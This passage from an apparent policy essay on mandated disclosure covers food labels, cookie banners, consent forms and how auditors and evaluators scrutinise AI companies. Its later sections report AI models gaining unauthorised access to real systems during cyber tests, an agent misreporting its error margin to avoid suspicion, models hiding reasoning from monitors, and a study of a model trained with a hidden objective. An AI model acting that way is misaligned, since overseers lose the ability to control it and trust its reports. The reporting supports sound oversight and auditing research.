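Vermont's labelling law, which took effect on 1 July 2016, tested the prediction. A federal law replaced it within weeks, but the labels stayed on packages for months. *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) compared 7,871 survey responses from Vermont and the rest of the United States. On a scale from 1 to 5, average opposition in Vermont fell from 3.85 before the labels to 3.62 afterwards, while the average elsewhere rose slightly, from 3.23 to 3.27. Relative to the rest of the country, opposition in Vermont fell by about 0.28 points.

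Kolodinsky and Lusk's headline figure, a 19% reduction, is about twice as large in points (0.59). It comes from a model that allows Vermont and the rest of the country to follow different trends. The averages from the individual surveys call for more caution:

| Survey | Vermont (opposition) | Rest of the US (concern) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
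| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| November 2016 (after labels) | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 (after labels) | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

Opposition in Vermont peaked just before the law took effect, dropped sharply, and by March 2017 was back where it had been three years earlier. Much of the measured improvement depends on that peak. The two populations also answered different questions, one about support for GM ingredients and the other about health hazards. This doesn't matter if the gap between answers to the two questions stays constant, but a news story could easily shift answers to one more than the other.

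The data are still hard to reconcile with a lasting scare, which should have left opposition in Vermont higher after the labels than before. They are weaker evidence that labels win people over. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that a label may give shoppers a sense of control, but they did not test this. Lusk also guessed, in an article by Wallheimer for Purdue University, that people saw the label on brands they already trusted and concluded that the ingredients must be all right.

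Alex Leone, then a Harvard law student, raised a different objection to Sunstein's argument. *Labeling GM Foods* (Leone, 2016) contends that a government can correct a false inference without withholding the fact. American milk sold as free of the growth hormone rBST carries a disclaimer that tests have found no significant difference from other milk, and a GM label could carry a similar one. Many existing labels imply no danger anyway, such as "from concentrate" on orange juice or the country of origin on olive oil.

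Leone's deeper objection is that it is paternalistic to keep a fact from adults because they might misuse it. People may also want to know whether food is genetically modified for reasons other than safety. They may object to the herbicides used on GM crops, or to the effect of GM farming on small landowners. A Jewish shopper might want to know that a genetically engineered salmon contains a gene from the ocean pout, which is not kosher.

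This shows that a GM label can be useful to a well-informed person, but it doesn't show which facts deserve a compulsory label. Packages have limited room, and people could have personal reasons to want hundreds of facts about how their food was made. Leone argues for the GM label on the grounds that most Americans asked for it, but the DNA survey undermines that argument. He also assumes that labelling costs almost nothing, but an earlier Cato Institute article reported that compulsory GM labels added costs to trade in food and restricted access to markets.

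Sunstein's prediction has so far been more accurate for AI than for GM food, since AI labels lower trust even in sound work and true headlines. But the experiments that found this mostly measured people's first reaction to an unfamiliar label, whereas people in Vermont had months to get used to GM labels. Leone's remedy also has some support, since Altay and Gilardi's label did no detectable harm when its definition was mild enough.

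### Which AI disclosures resemble a nutrient panel

A sugar label is a content label, which gives a property of the product itself, such as 22 grams of sugar per 100 grams. A genetic engineering label is a process label, which describes how the product was made, and two products made in different ways can be identical. The striking results for producers all come from content labels, and they depend on three features of nutrients. A laboratory can measure the sugar in any box of cereal from any shop, the amount affects the buyer's health, and the company can often reduce it and still sell cereal.

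"Made with AI" has none of these features to the same degree. No test reliably shows whether AI wrote a given paragraph. The label doesn't tell readers whether the paragraph is true, and a company can't have less of the property in the way that a cereal can have less sugar. It can only stop using AI, which may make the text better or worse, or leave off the label and hope that nobody finds out. Other AI disclosures are closer to a nutrient panel:

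| AI disclosure | What it reports | Closest food label | How a company could improve what it must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label on a picture | How someone made it | Process | Use no AI |
| Notice that an employer uses an automated hiring tool | How the employer screens applicants | Process | Stop using the tool |
| Results of a bias audit of that tool | How its results differ between groups | Content | Retrain or replace the tool |
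| Error rate of an AI medical device | How often it is wrong | Content | Improve the device or limit its use |
| Intent disclosure by a chatbot | What the company told it to achieve | Partly content | Rewrite the instructions |

Intent disclosure fits the comparison with food labels awkwardly because no laboratory could measure intent, but it might still lead producers to change the product. A campaign that had to publish the instruction "do not reveal that you are trying to persuade" would have a good reason to delete it. Deleting it would benefit everyone who used the chatbot, including those who skipped the notice. Dariush Mozaffarian, senior author on Shangguan and colleagues' review, told Tufts Now that companies may find additives easier to change than fat or calories that occur naturally in food. A chatbot's instructions are like an additive in this respect, but its tendency to invent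 facts is harder to change because a company can't remove it by deleting a line.

Even a process label can change what producers do if the law lets them avoid the label by doing something useful. Article 50's exemption for AI-written articles under editorial review works this way, so a publisher that fears the label will put readers off may pay an editor to check the article. If the editor catches errors, readers get a better article without seeing a label, just as Chilean shoppers got yogurt with less sugar. But the publisher, like the cereal makers who stopped just below the limit, has a reason to do the least that the exemption requires. A regulator can measure the sugar in a cereal but would find it much harder to tell from a finished article whether the editor read it carefully.

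Chile's experience also suggests that an AI label will help people choose only when some of the products they are comparing carry it and others don't. In food categories that accounted for 59% of spending, either virtually all products had warnings or virtually none did, so the warnings could not help shoppers choose between products in the same category. If AI helps to make nearly every online advertisement, labelling them all will not help people tell them apart either. A published error rate still would, because it can differ between products that all use AI.

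Error rates are harder to standardise than sugar content, though. A cereal contains the same amount of sugar wherever it is eaten, but a hiring tool that treats men and women equally at one company may not do so at another with different applicants. Cereal makers who aimed for the limit had to take out sugar, whereas a developer who knows which test the regulator will use can tune the system to that test without making it more reliable elsewhere.

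Process labels still have value, because some readers care who made a poem, just as the Jewish shopper cares about the salmon. But the benefit goes mainly to people who read the label and care about it. A government that requires such a label can't count on producers to spread the benefit to everyone else, so it matters more how many people want the information and whether they can trust it.

A notice from the Vienna bank that AI helped score an application is a process label. A closer equivalent of the nutrient panel would be the share of refusals that the bank later reversed because its data were wrong. Few customers would compare banks on that figure, but a bank that feared losing even a few might start checking for debts that applicants had already repaid. Or it might reject more complaints because that is cheaper, which would improve the published figure but make the bank's decisions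 worse.

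## Evidence from consent forms, contracts and privacy notices

Most of the information that companies must give people takes longer to read than a sugar warning on a box. When the Vienna applicant applies for her loan online, she has to get past a cookie banner, a privacy policy and the bank's terms, and a notice about automated scoring gives her one more thing to read. Lawmakers have relied on such documents for decades, so researchers have had time to study how many people open them, how much people understand, and how those who must disclose something behave afterwards.

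### Licences that almost nobody opens

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the end-user licence agreement, the contract that governs use of the program, and most of those who opened it read only a small part.

People also visit such websites to find a manual or get help, so Bakos and colleagues tried several definitions of a shopper in their 2009 working version, which covered 66 companies. The definitions ranged from anyone who viewed two pages to only those who began to pay. Under each one, only 0.1% or 0.2% of shoppers opened the licence. Even that is a generous measure of reading, because it includes anyone who had the licence open for more than a second. However, the study left out companies that make buyers click "I agree"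 at checkout, so it measured only reading that people chose to do.

The few people who opened licences did so more often at small companies and for free software, where they had more reason to be suspicious. That fits the rival hypothesis, since people read more when they expect to gain more from reading. Making the licence easier to find did not get more people to read it, and Bakos and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is the effort of reading and understanding it. The bank's link may therefore make its explanation easier to find without getting many more applicants to read it.

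*Social media users tricked into giving up firstborn child* describes how Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested whether people read terms of service. They asked 543 undergraduates to sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network whose terms, based on LinkedIn's, required users to hand over their first-born child. Almost nobody noticed, according to SBS's *A (fake, but still) terms-of-service contract*. Oeldorf-Hirsch concludes in ScienceBlog that "notice and choice", the practice of telling people what data a company collects and letting them decide, is broken.

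The experiment shows that the students didn't read the terms, but it doesn't show that this harmed them, because no court would enforce such a clause. Someone who assumes that a well-known service has no outrageous terms is usually right, since other people would have complained. That assumption is less safe with new services, including many AI products.

### What patients and research volunteers understand

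People understand much more when the decision concerns their health, though still not everything. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of 135 groups of trial participants. On average, 75.8% understood that they could withdraw at any time, and 74.7% understood each of two other points, the nature of the study and that taking part was voluntary.

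These averages don't show how many people understood all three points. If understanding one point were unrelated to understanding another, the share would be 0.758 × 0.747 × 0.747, or 42%. The true figure is probably higher, because someone who understands one point is more likely to understand the next, but it can't exceed 74.7%.

*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 attempts to improve participants' understanding, all tested in randomised trials. They included videos, redesigned forms, longer discussions and quizzes with feedback. Redesigned forms and longer discussions helped most. Yet *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) describes patients' understanding as limited.

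A loan officer could similarly go through an explanation with a refused applicant and check that she has understood it. That would take staff time for every refusal, whereas sending a link to the explanation takes almost none. If the law requires only that the bank provide an explanation, the bank has no reason to choose the conversation.

### Cookie banners and the supply of attention

European websites need consent before they store most cookies, small files that can track what people do online. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) tested different consent notices on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. When the notice was a bar across the top of the page, 2.9% of visitors interacted with it, compared with 37.1% when it was a box at the bottom left, where it covered more of the text. When visitors had to tick the boxes themselves, fewer than 0.1% allowed cookies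 for every purpose. Adding a link to the privacy policy did not lead more people to interact with the notice.

American users seemed far more willing to accept cookies. In *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025), 563 people installed a browser extension that showed them experimental banners and, where possible, carried out their choices. When the banners showed every option, they accepted all cookies 61% of the time during a week of ordinary browsing. Moving "reject all" behind an extra click cut rejections from 14% to about 5%. Just over half (52.2%) wrongly believed that closing the banner would reject cookies, although most American websites treat closing it as acceptance.

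The two experiments differ in country and design, and most visitors to the German site left within ten seconds. Even so, the gap between acceptance rates of under 0.1% and 61% shows how strongly the default and layout affect the result, and can hardly reflect differences in how much people value privacy. Similarly, if a bank using AI hid the option of a human review in a settings menu and hardly anyone used it, the bank could not conclude that its customers were happy with the algorithm.

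Banners also take time. Farronato and colleagues' participants spent an average of 7.34 seconds on each one. If all of the roughly 53 websites they visited in a week showed a banner, they would spend about six and a half minutes on banners that week, worth $4 at the average American wage.

Repetition may also teach people to dismiss notices without looking, which psychologists call habituation. The direct evidence for this is weak. Farronato and colleagues showed some participants a banner at most once every ten minutes and others at most once an hour, and found no significant difference in their choices. But the study lasted only a week, which is too short to measure how years of banners have affected people's habits. Participants also closed the standard banner without choosing 22% of the time when browsing for their own purposes, compared with 8% on websites the researchers had asked them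 to visit.

People can have good reason to ignore notices even without habituation. In an invented example, each notice takes a minute to read, and one in 200 contains information that saves the reader €10. If she values her time at €15 an hour, reading a notice takes 25 cents' worth of time and saves her 5 cents on average, so she skips them all, including the useful one. If lawmakers required only the most useful notices, and one in 20 saved her €10, the average saving would be 50 cents and the notices would be worth reading. Each trivial notice therefore makes people less likely to read the important ones. One advantage of the exceptions in Article 50 of the AI Act is that they spare readers visible labels on text such as product descriptions.

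The EU is now trying to reduce the number of cookie banners. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a separate law from the one that amended the AI Act. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the proposal was partly meant to "limit consent fatigue". Bruegel's *EU data processing consent reform must account for market incentives* (2025) describes the main changes. Low-risk uses of data would need no consent, people could refuse with one click, websites would have to wait six months before asking again, and browsers could send a person's choice to every site automatically.

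The member states agreed on a weaker version on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that they rejected the automatic browser signal. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that they would exempt six purposes from consent, including measuring the audience for advertisements matched only to the page, and let sites ask again four months after a refusal, a shorter wait than before. None of this is law yet, and negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position, which Rudl expects in February.

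Farronato and colleagues estimate that a browser setting that lets users choose once would be worth $3.70 a week more to each user than the best possible banner, mainly because it saves time. The estimate comes from a model of American users and leaves out effects on anyone else, such as websites that depend on advertising. A similar setting for AI could let someone ask once for human customer service wherever a company offers it, instead of reading a notice in every chat window.

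### When disclosure makes advice worse

An ignored notice mostly wastes effort, but disclosure can also change how the person disclosing behaves. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with advisers who had a conflict of interest. Clients estimated the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high, and some of their clients were told this. The advisers exaggerated more when the conflict was disclosed. Their clients didn't discount the advice enough to make up for this, and their estimates were worse than those of clients who weren't told about the conflict.

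The researchers give two reasons for the extra exaggeration. An adviser who expects the client to discount the advice can raise the figure to compensate. The adviser may also feel that exaggerating is morally acceptable because the client has had fair warning.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a jar holds €20. Without disclosure, the adviser says €24 and the client subtracts €1, so the client's estimate is €3 too high. With disclosure, the adviser says €28 and the client subtracts €3, so the estimate is €5 too high even though the client is more sceptical. Disclosure helps in such cases only if it increases the client's discount by more than it increases the adviser's exaggeration.

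*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both reasons further and again found that disclosure can backfire. Other experiments have had better results. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge evidence that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. They doubt that this applies to medicine, because disclosure worked best in experiments that made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. Cain was defending his own earlier result, but the objection is reasonable, since a doctor with a conflict of interest may sincerely believe in the treatment.

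Reputation might also keep advisers honest. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy let advisers build a reputation in a similar experiment with coin jars. They still conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the conflict of interest worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

These results expose a gap in the evidence on intent disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot followed the same instructions whether or not people knew its goal, so their experiment measured only how the audience responded. A real campaign could react by telling the chatbot to push harder, and the people writing its instructions might feel that disclosure gave them moral licence to do so. Since the disclosure halved the chatbot's effect, the campaign would have to make it about twice as persuasive to compensate, which would probably be difficult. Still, this would be the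 opposite of the cereal makers' response, which was to cut sugar.

A notice can also shift responsibility to the person who receives it. Wilkinson Ryan (2023) reports that most people consider agreement to standard terms less meaningful than agreement to negotiated terms, yet still hold consumers to both. A chatbot's warning that it can make mistakes may work the same way. If the chatbot tells a user the wrong dose of a medicine, the company can point to the warning, and other people may blame the user for not checking. The warning protects her only if she can check the answer, and someone who could easily check it had less need of the chatbot. This is an inference from contracts, and an experiment could test it by asking people to assign blame for the same error with and without the warning.

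### The case against mandated disclosure

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think such failures are typical. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". The argument in Schneider and Ben-Shahar (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Lawmakers require disclosure to inform people and improve their decisions.
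2. Studies of many such laws find that they do neither.
3. The causes are hard to remove. Disclosure is politically attractive, companies have little incentive to make it work, and people can't make good use of it.
4. Mandates also have side effects that often hurt the people they should protect.
5. Lawmakers should therefore stop relying on disclosure. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, want them to decide which problems need regulation and what would really help.

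The licence data and NameDrop support the claim that long disclosure documents rarely inform anyone, but the claim goes too far if it is applied to all disclosure. *Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, objects that Ben-Shahar and Schneider ignore many situations where disclosure seems to work. Chile's food warnings are one example, because shoppers responded when a warning gave them new information.

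Clearer consent forms improved understanding, so some of the problems can be fixed. But simplifying one notice doesn't reduce the number of notices, and companies may prefer a bad notice. Bruegel cites research in which fewer than 15% of the 10,000 most popular European websites had a consent banner that fully complied with the GDPR. A bank whose explanations lead to complaints also has a reason to keep them vague.

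In 1979 Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde made the economic argument that a minority of informed buyers can protect the majority who don't read contracts. If a seller can't tell who reads the contract, it has to offer everyone the terms that readers would accept, or lose the readers to a competitor. Courts and scholars have used this argument to oppose regulation of standard contracts.

Bakos and colleagues designed their study to test this idea. In one of Schwartz and Wilde's numerical examples, a third of buyers are informed, but the actual share is 0.2%, more than 160 times smaller. The earlier condition for changing a cereal recipe, r × m > k, shows why this matters. If a company makes $30 on each copy of a program and would lose every one of the 0.2% who read the licence, unfair terms cost it an average of 6 cents a copy. It will offer a fairer term only if that costs less than 6 cents a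 copy. Bakos and colleagues estimated the cost of providing maintenance and support, and found that a seller would do better to lose every reader than to offer that one term. They think this would probably still hold if there were ten to a hundred times as many readers.

The informed-minority argument is therefore more plausible for a warning on a cereal box than for a contract behind a link. AI explanations seem more like the contract, judging by how few Polish borrowers asked for an explanation. Bakos and colleagues do not conclude that licence terms must be unfair, because a company may also fear for its reputation. One journalist who reads the terms could do more damage to it than a thousand readers who quietly buy elsewhere.

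Disclosure does harm under some designs, as the coin jars show, but not always. The recommendation to regulate directly has some appeal in the Vienna applicant's case. A rule requiring the bank to delete repaid debts from its data would, if enforced, help her more than a page listing the data it used.

### What a consent form does when nobody reads it

Ben-Shahar and Schneider judge disclosure by whether it improves decisions, but a consent form also gives the patient authority over what happens to her. A surgeon needs her permission to operate, and she can refuse for any reason, even if she has not read the form. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe informed consent as a basic concept of medicine based on autonomy, people's right to decide for themselves. They also consider patients' comprehension essential to its ethical viability. A patient can refuse without understanding every detail,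 but she must know that she is allowed to, and about a quarter of trial participants did not understand that they could withdraw.

A form also creates a record. If a surgeon does something the patient did not agree to, the form is evidence. A dated notice telling the Vienna applicant that a model scored her could serve the same purpose in a complaint two years later, even though she ignored it at the time. But the notice can also help the bank show that it told her.

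An ethics board usually reviews a study's plan and consent form before anyone takes part. A researcher who has to describe a risk to the board may decide to remove it, and the board can demand changes. The review can therefore protect participants who never read the form. The AI Act does not require a similar board to approve a chatbot's notice before the public sees it.

AI notices also tend to inform people without asking their permission. A New York job candidate who learns that an automated tool will screen her can withdraw her application, but if she needs the job, the notice can't change what she does. Many people seem to think they have as little choice about cookies. In Utz and colleagues' follow-up survey, respondents often said they consented because they thought the website would not work otherwise.

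The notice can still matter to someone who objects to being deceived or judged by a machine, even if she can do nothing about it. Telling her respects her right to know. But this takes little effort from the company, and it doesn't give her the authority that a patient has. The Vienna applicant could go to another bank, although that won't help if every bank buys the same score. Where Article 22 of the GDPR applies, she can usually also ask for a human to review the decision. A notice that explained how to request a review would give her a reason to read it.

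## How regulators, auditors and other experts use disclosure

Disclosures about AI, like researchers' consent forms, have expert readers as well as public ones. These experts use documents that the public rarely sees, and their needs differ:

| Who | What they need | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Technical documentation, logs, incident reports | Order changes, impose fines |
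| Outside evaluators | Access to models, training records, internal test results and staff | Judge a company's safety claims |
| Courts and claimants' lawyers | Reasons for a decision, and the rules and data behind it | Overturn the decision |
| Journalists | Published audits, public registers, evaluators' findings | Bring a fault to public attention |
| Clinicians | Error rates for patients like theirs, and enough about how the system works to know when to doubt it | Accept or reject its advice |
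| Buyers, such as banks | The vendor's documentation and test results | Choose another product |

The public benefits from institutional disclosure only if these experts find real faults and somebody corrects them.

### Two mistakes in an Arkansas algorithm

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care people with disabilities would get. Colin Lecher described the results in The Verge in 2018. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, and nobody could tell her why. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer, challenged the system in court, and the state had to answer questions about how it worked.

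The answers revealed two mistakes. The software vendor had used a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes problems. Cerebral palsy was also coded wrongly, which led to incorrect results for hundreds of people, most of whom got too few hours.

Finding this mistake took someone who could compare the intended rules with what the software did. A list of factors would not have helped Dobbs, because it could have accurately named cerebral palsy without revealing that the software handled it wrongly. The benefit of finding the mistake went far beyond the people who sued, and this wider benefit is the *s* in the earlier loan example. But it took a lawsuit to get the information, and people lived with too little care in the meantime.

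### Records that nobody had searched

The Arkansas algorithm followed fixed rules that an expert could check one by one. Developers of large AI models have far more material to search. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during three cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic found the incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts.

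Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes what that search had missed. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, staff found another set of tests with internet access. It contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. The company found it only because an outsider was going to look at the transcripts.

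Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe. Finding the known cases is some evidence that the search works, but a model reviewing related models may miss the same kinds of misconduct that its developers missed.

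The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately enabled and the usual safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute published a report on 4 August, and Anthropic then studied the transcripts itself.

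### What METR learned from the private risk report

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of them using material the public can't see. For an earlier pilot review, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August 2026 report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently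 ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic's internal report contained examples that the company had left out of the public version. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally skilled reader with only the public report would have been too optimistic. METR's review was fairly light, since it relied only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during publication.

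Earlier reviews had also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion more than with its argument. In March 2026, METR judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible". It pointed out minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. METR would have been less confident with the inside information alone, and relied partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

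The second review concerned the danger that AI could automate research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

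The private and public versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company told the public the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The public statement may have been correct, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

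METR published its own assessment of that speed-up, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day as the November review. The assessment reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it was unable to discuss.

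Most people will encounter such an assessment only through journalists. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. Brinsa's narrower summary is that most METR staff who worked on the assessment thought the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast *on well-specified tasks*. News coverage can bring an expert's finding to many more people than would read the original, but it may leave out qualifications.

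### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks could arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and outsiders can't check those procedures by testing the model.

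In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that publishing some safety information would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators see it and report their conclusions instead. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

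OpenAI followed in November by reaching agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access is narrower, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts it with the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement that gives outside experts access to a company's models. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and review some of OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant any further access they request. It pays for computing but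 not for Transluce's work. Transluce controls its report, though OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information.

Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives an unredacted version, so somebody outside the research teams will see those findings. But if Apollo Research is right that grave risks can arise before release, the public will not see some of the most important results under this rule.

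Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the company's control over them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask the team to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The team can publish what an employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently.

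Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a month. If the logs don't show this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research can report that OpenAI refused a confirmation and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't reveal what the engineer said. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential. Readers of such an explanation learn that something is missing, but they don't learn enough to judge how serious it is. The lawyers in Arkansas were in a stronger position, because a court could require the state to answer.

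### Looking inside a model

An auditor who can only question a model has to judge it by its answers. METR's March review warned that a model may recognise that it is being tested, which would weaken the results. Interpretability research gives auditors evidence from the model's internal activity as well. One common tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks that activity into thousands of "features", each of which tends to become active for a particular topic or kind of behaviour.

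Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested how far such tools help in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The audit went as follows:

1. The researchers trained a model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model learned, for example, to add chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because it had read that reward models liked this.
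2. They checked that the model also exploited flaws it had only read about. It had therefore acquired a general objective, to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.
3. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective looked for worrying behaviour and its cause. Three of them could inspect the model's internals and its training data. The fourth could only send it messages.
4. The teams with more access could look up which features were active during an odd answer and search the training data for related documents. They also tried to provoke the model into revealing itself.

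All three teams with fuller access identified the hidden objective, and the fourth did not. This supports giving auditors more than chat access, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from interpretability, because the same three teams also had the training data. The teams also had good reason to expect a hidden objective, unlike an auditor examining a model that may be harmless.

A case from 2026 shows how evidence from a model's internals can help explain behaviour that nobody planted. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes an AI agent that accidentally saw the correct answer to its task, then widened the margin of error it reported so that its result would not look "implausibly tight". Analysis of the model's internals found active features related to "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". This made it harder to argue that the agent was merely being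 cautious.

Such labels are still interpretations. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it, and one called "avoiding suspicion" might also respond to a detective novel. A stronger test is to suppress the feature and see whether the behaviour stops. Even if it does, the auditor has explained one behaviour and can't conclude that the model has no others.

Auditors rely partly on models' visible reasoning, which is relatively easy to read but is becoming a less reliable guide. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. It added that other methods can't yet fully replace monitoring this reasoning. A harmless chain of reasoning therefore gives an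 auditor less assurance today than it would have a year or two ago.

### How expert scrutiny fails

Experts can misread the tools made for them. Kaur and colleagues found in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) that data scientists trusted the output of common explanation tools too much, and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed. In earlier experiments, knowing a field gave people little protection against a persuasive rationale, so regulators shouldn't assume that their specialists will notice when a company's explanation is bad.

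Regulators may also fail to check the documents properly. New York City's hiring law requires employers to publish bias audits, and the city's consumer protection department enforces it. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies more carefully and found at least 17 potential cases.

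Evaluators may also be too close to the companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants, if they applied to METR, would probably force it to withdraw from the work. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

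Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but an AI company can ask its evaluators to leave, which a bank can't do with its supervisors. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to soften its findings. There is little sign that METR has done so. It published its criticism of the February report, and Anthropic gave it more access in October. That may reflect well on both organisations, but it is weak evidence of how a company would treat an evaluator whose findings threatened the release of a profitable model.

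Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, proposes a partial remedy in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just a verdict. Outside scientists could then judge how good the investigation was, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Competitors could also learn which safety methods work. She thinks talk of "verifying" companies' claims is premature, because most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove.

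Her proposal conflicts with the redactions that companies insist on. Some of the redacted material would help malicious actors, and a court or regulator might agree that it should stay secret, but the company usually decides. Under the GDPR, a supervisory authority or court settles disputes over trade secrets, but no comparable body rules on what METR or Transluce may publish.

### Clinicians who prefer a system they can understand

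Evaluators can at most advise against a system, but clinicians can refuse to use it. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, argue that developers therefore have a reason to build interpretable systems even if they are less accurate. A system that doctors don't use helps no patients, however accurate it is. This reason holds even if doctors' preference for interpretable systems is mere prejudice, as long as enough doctors share it.

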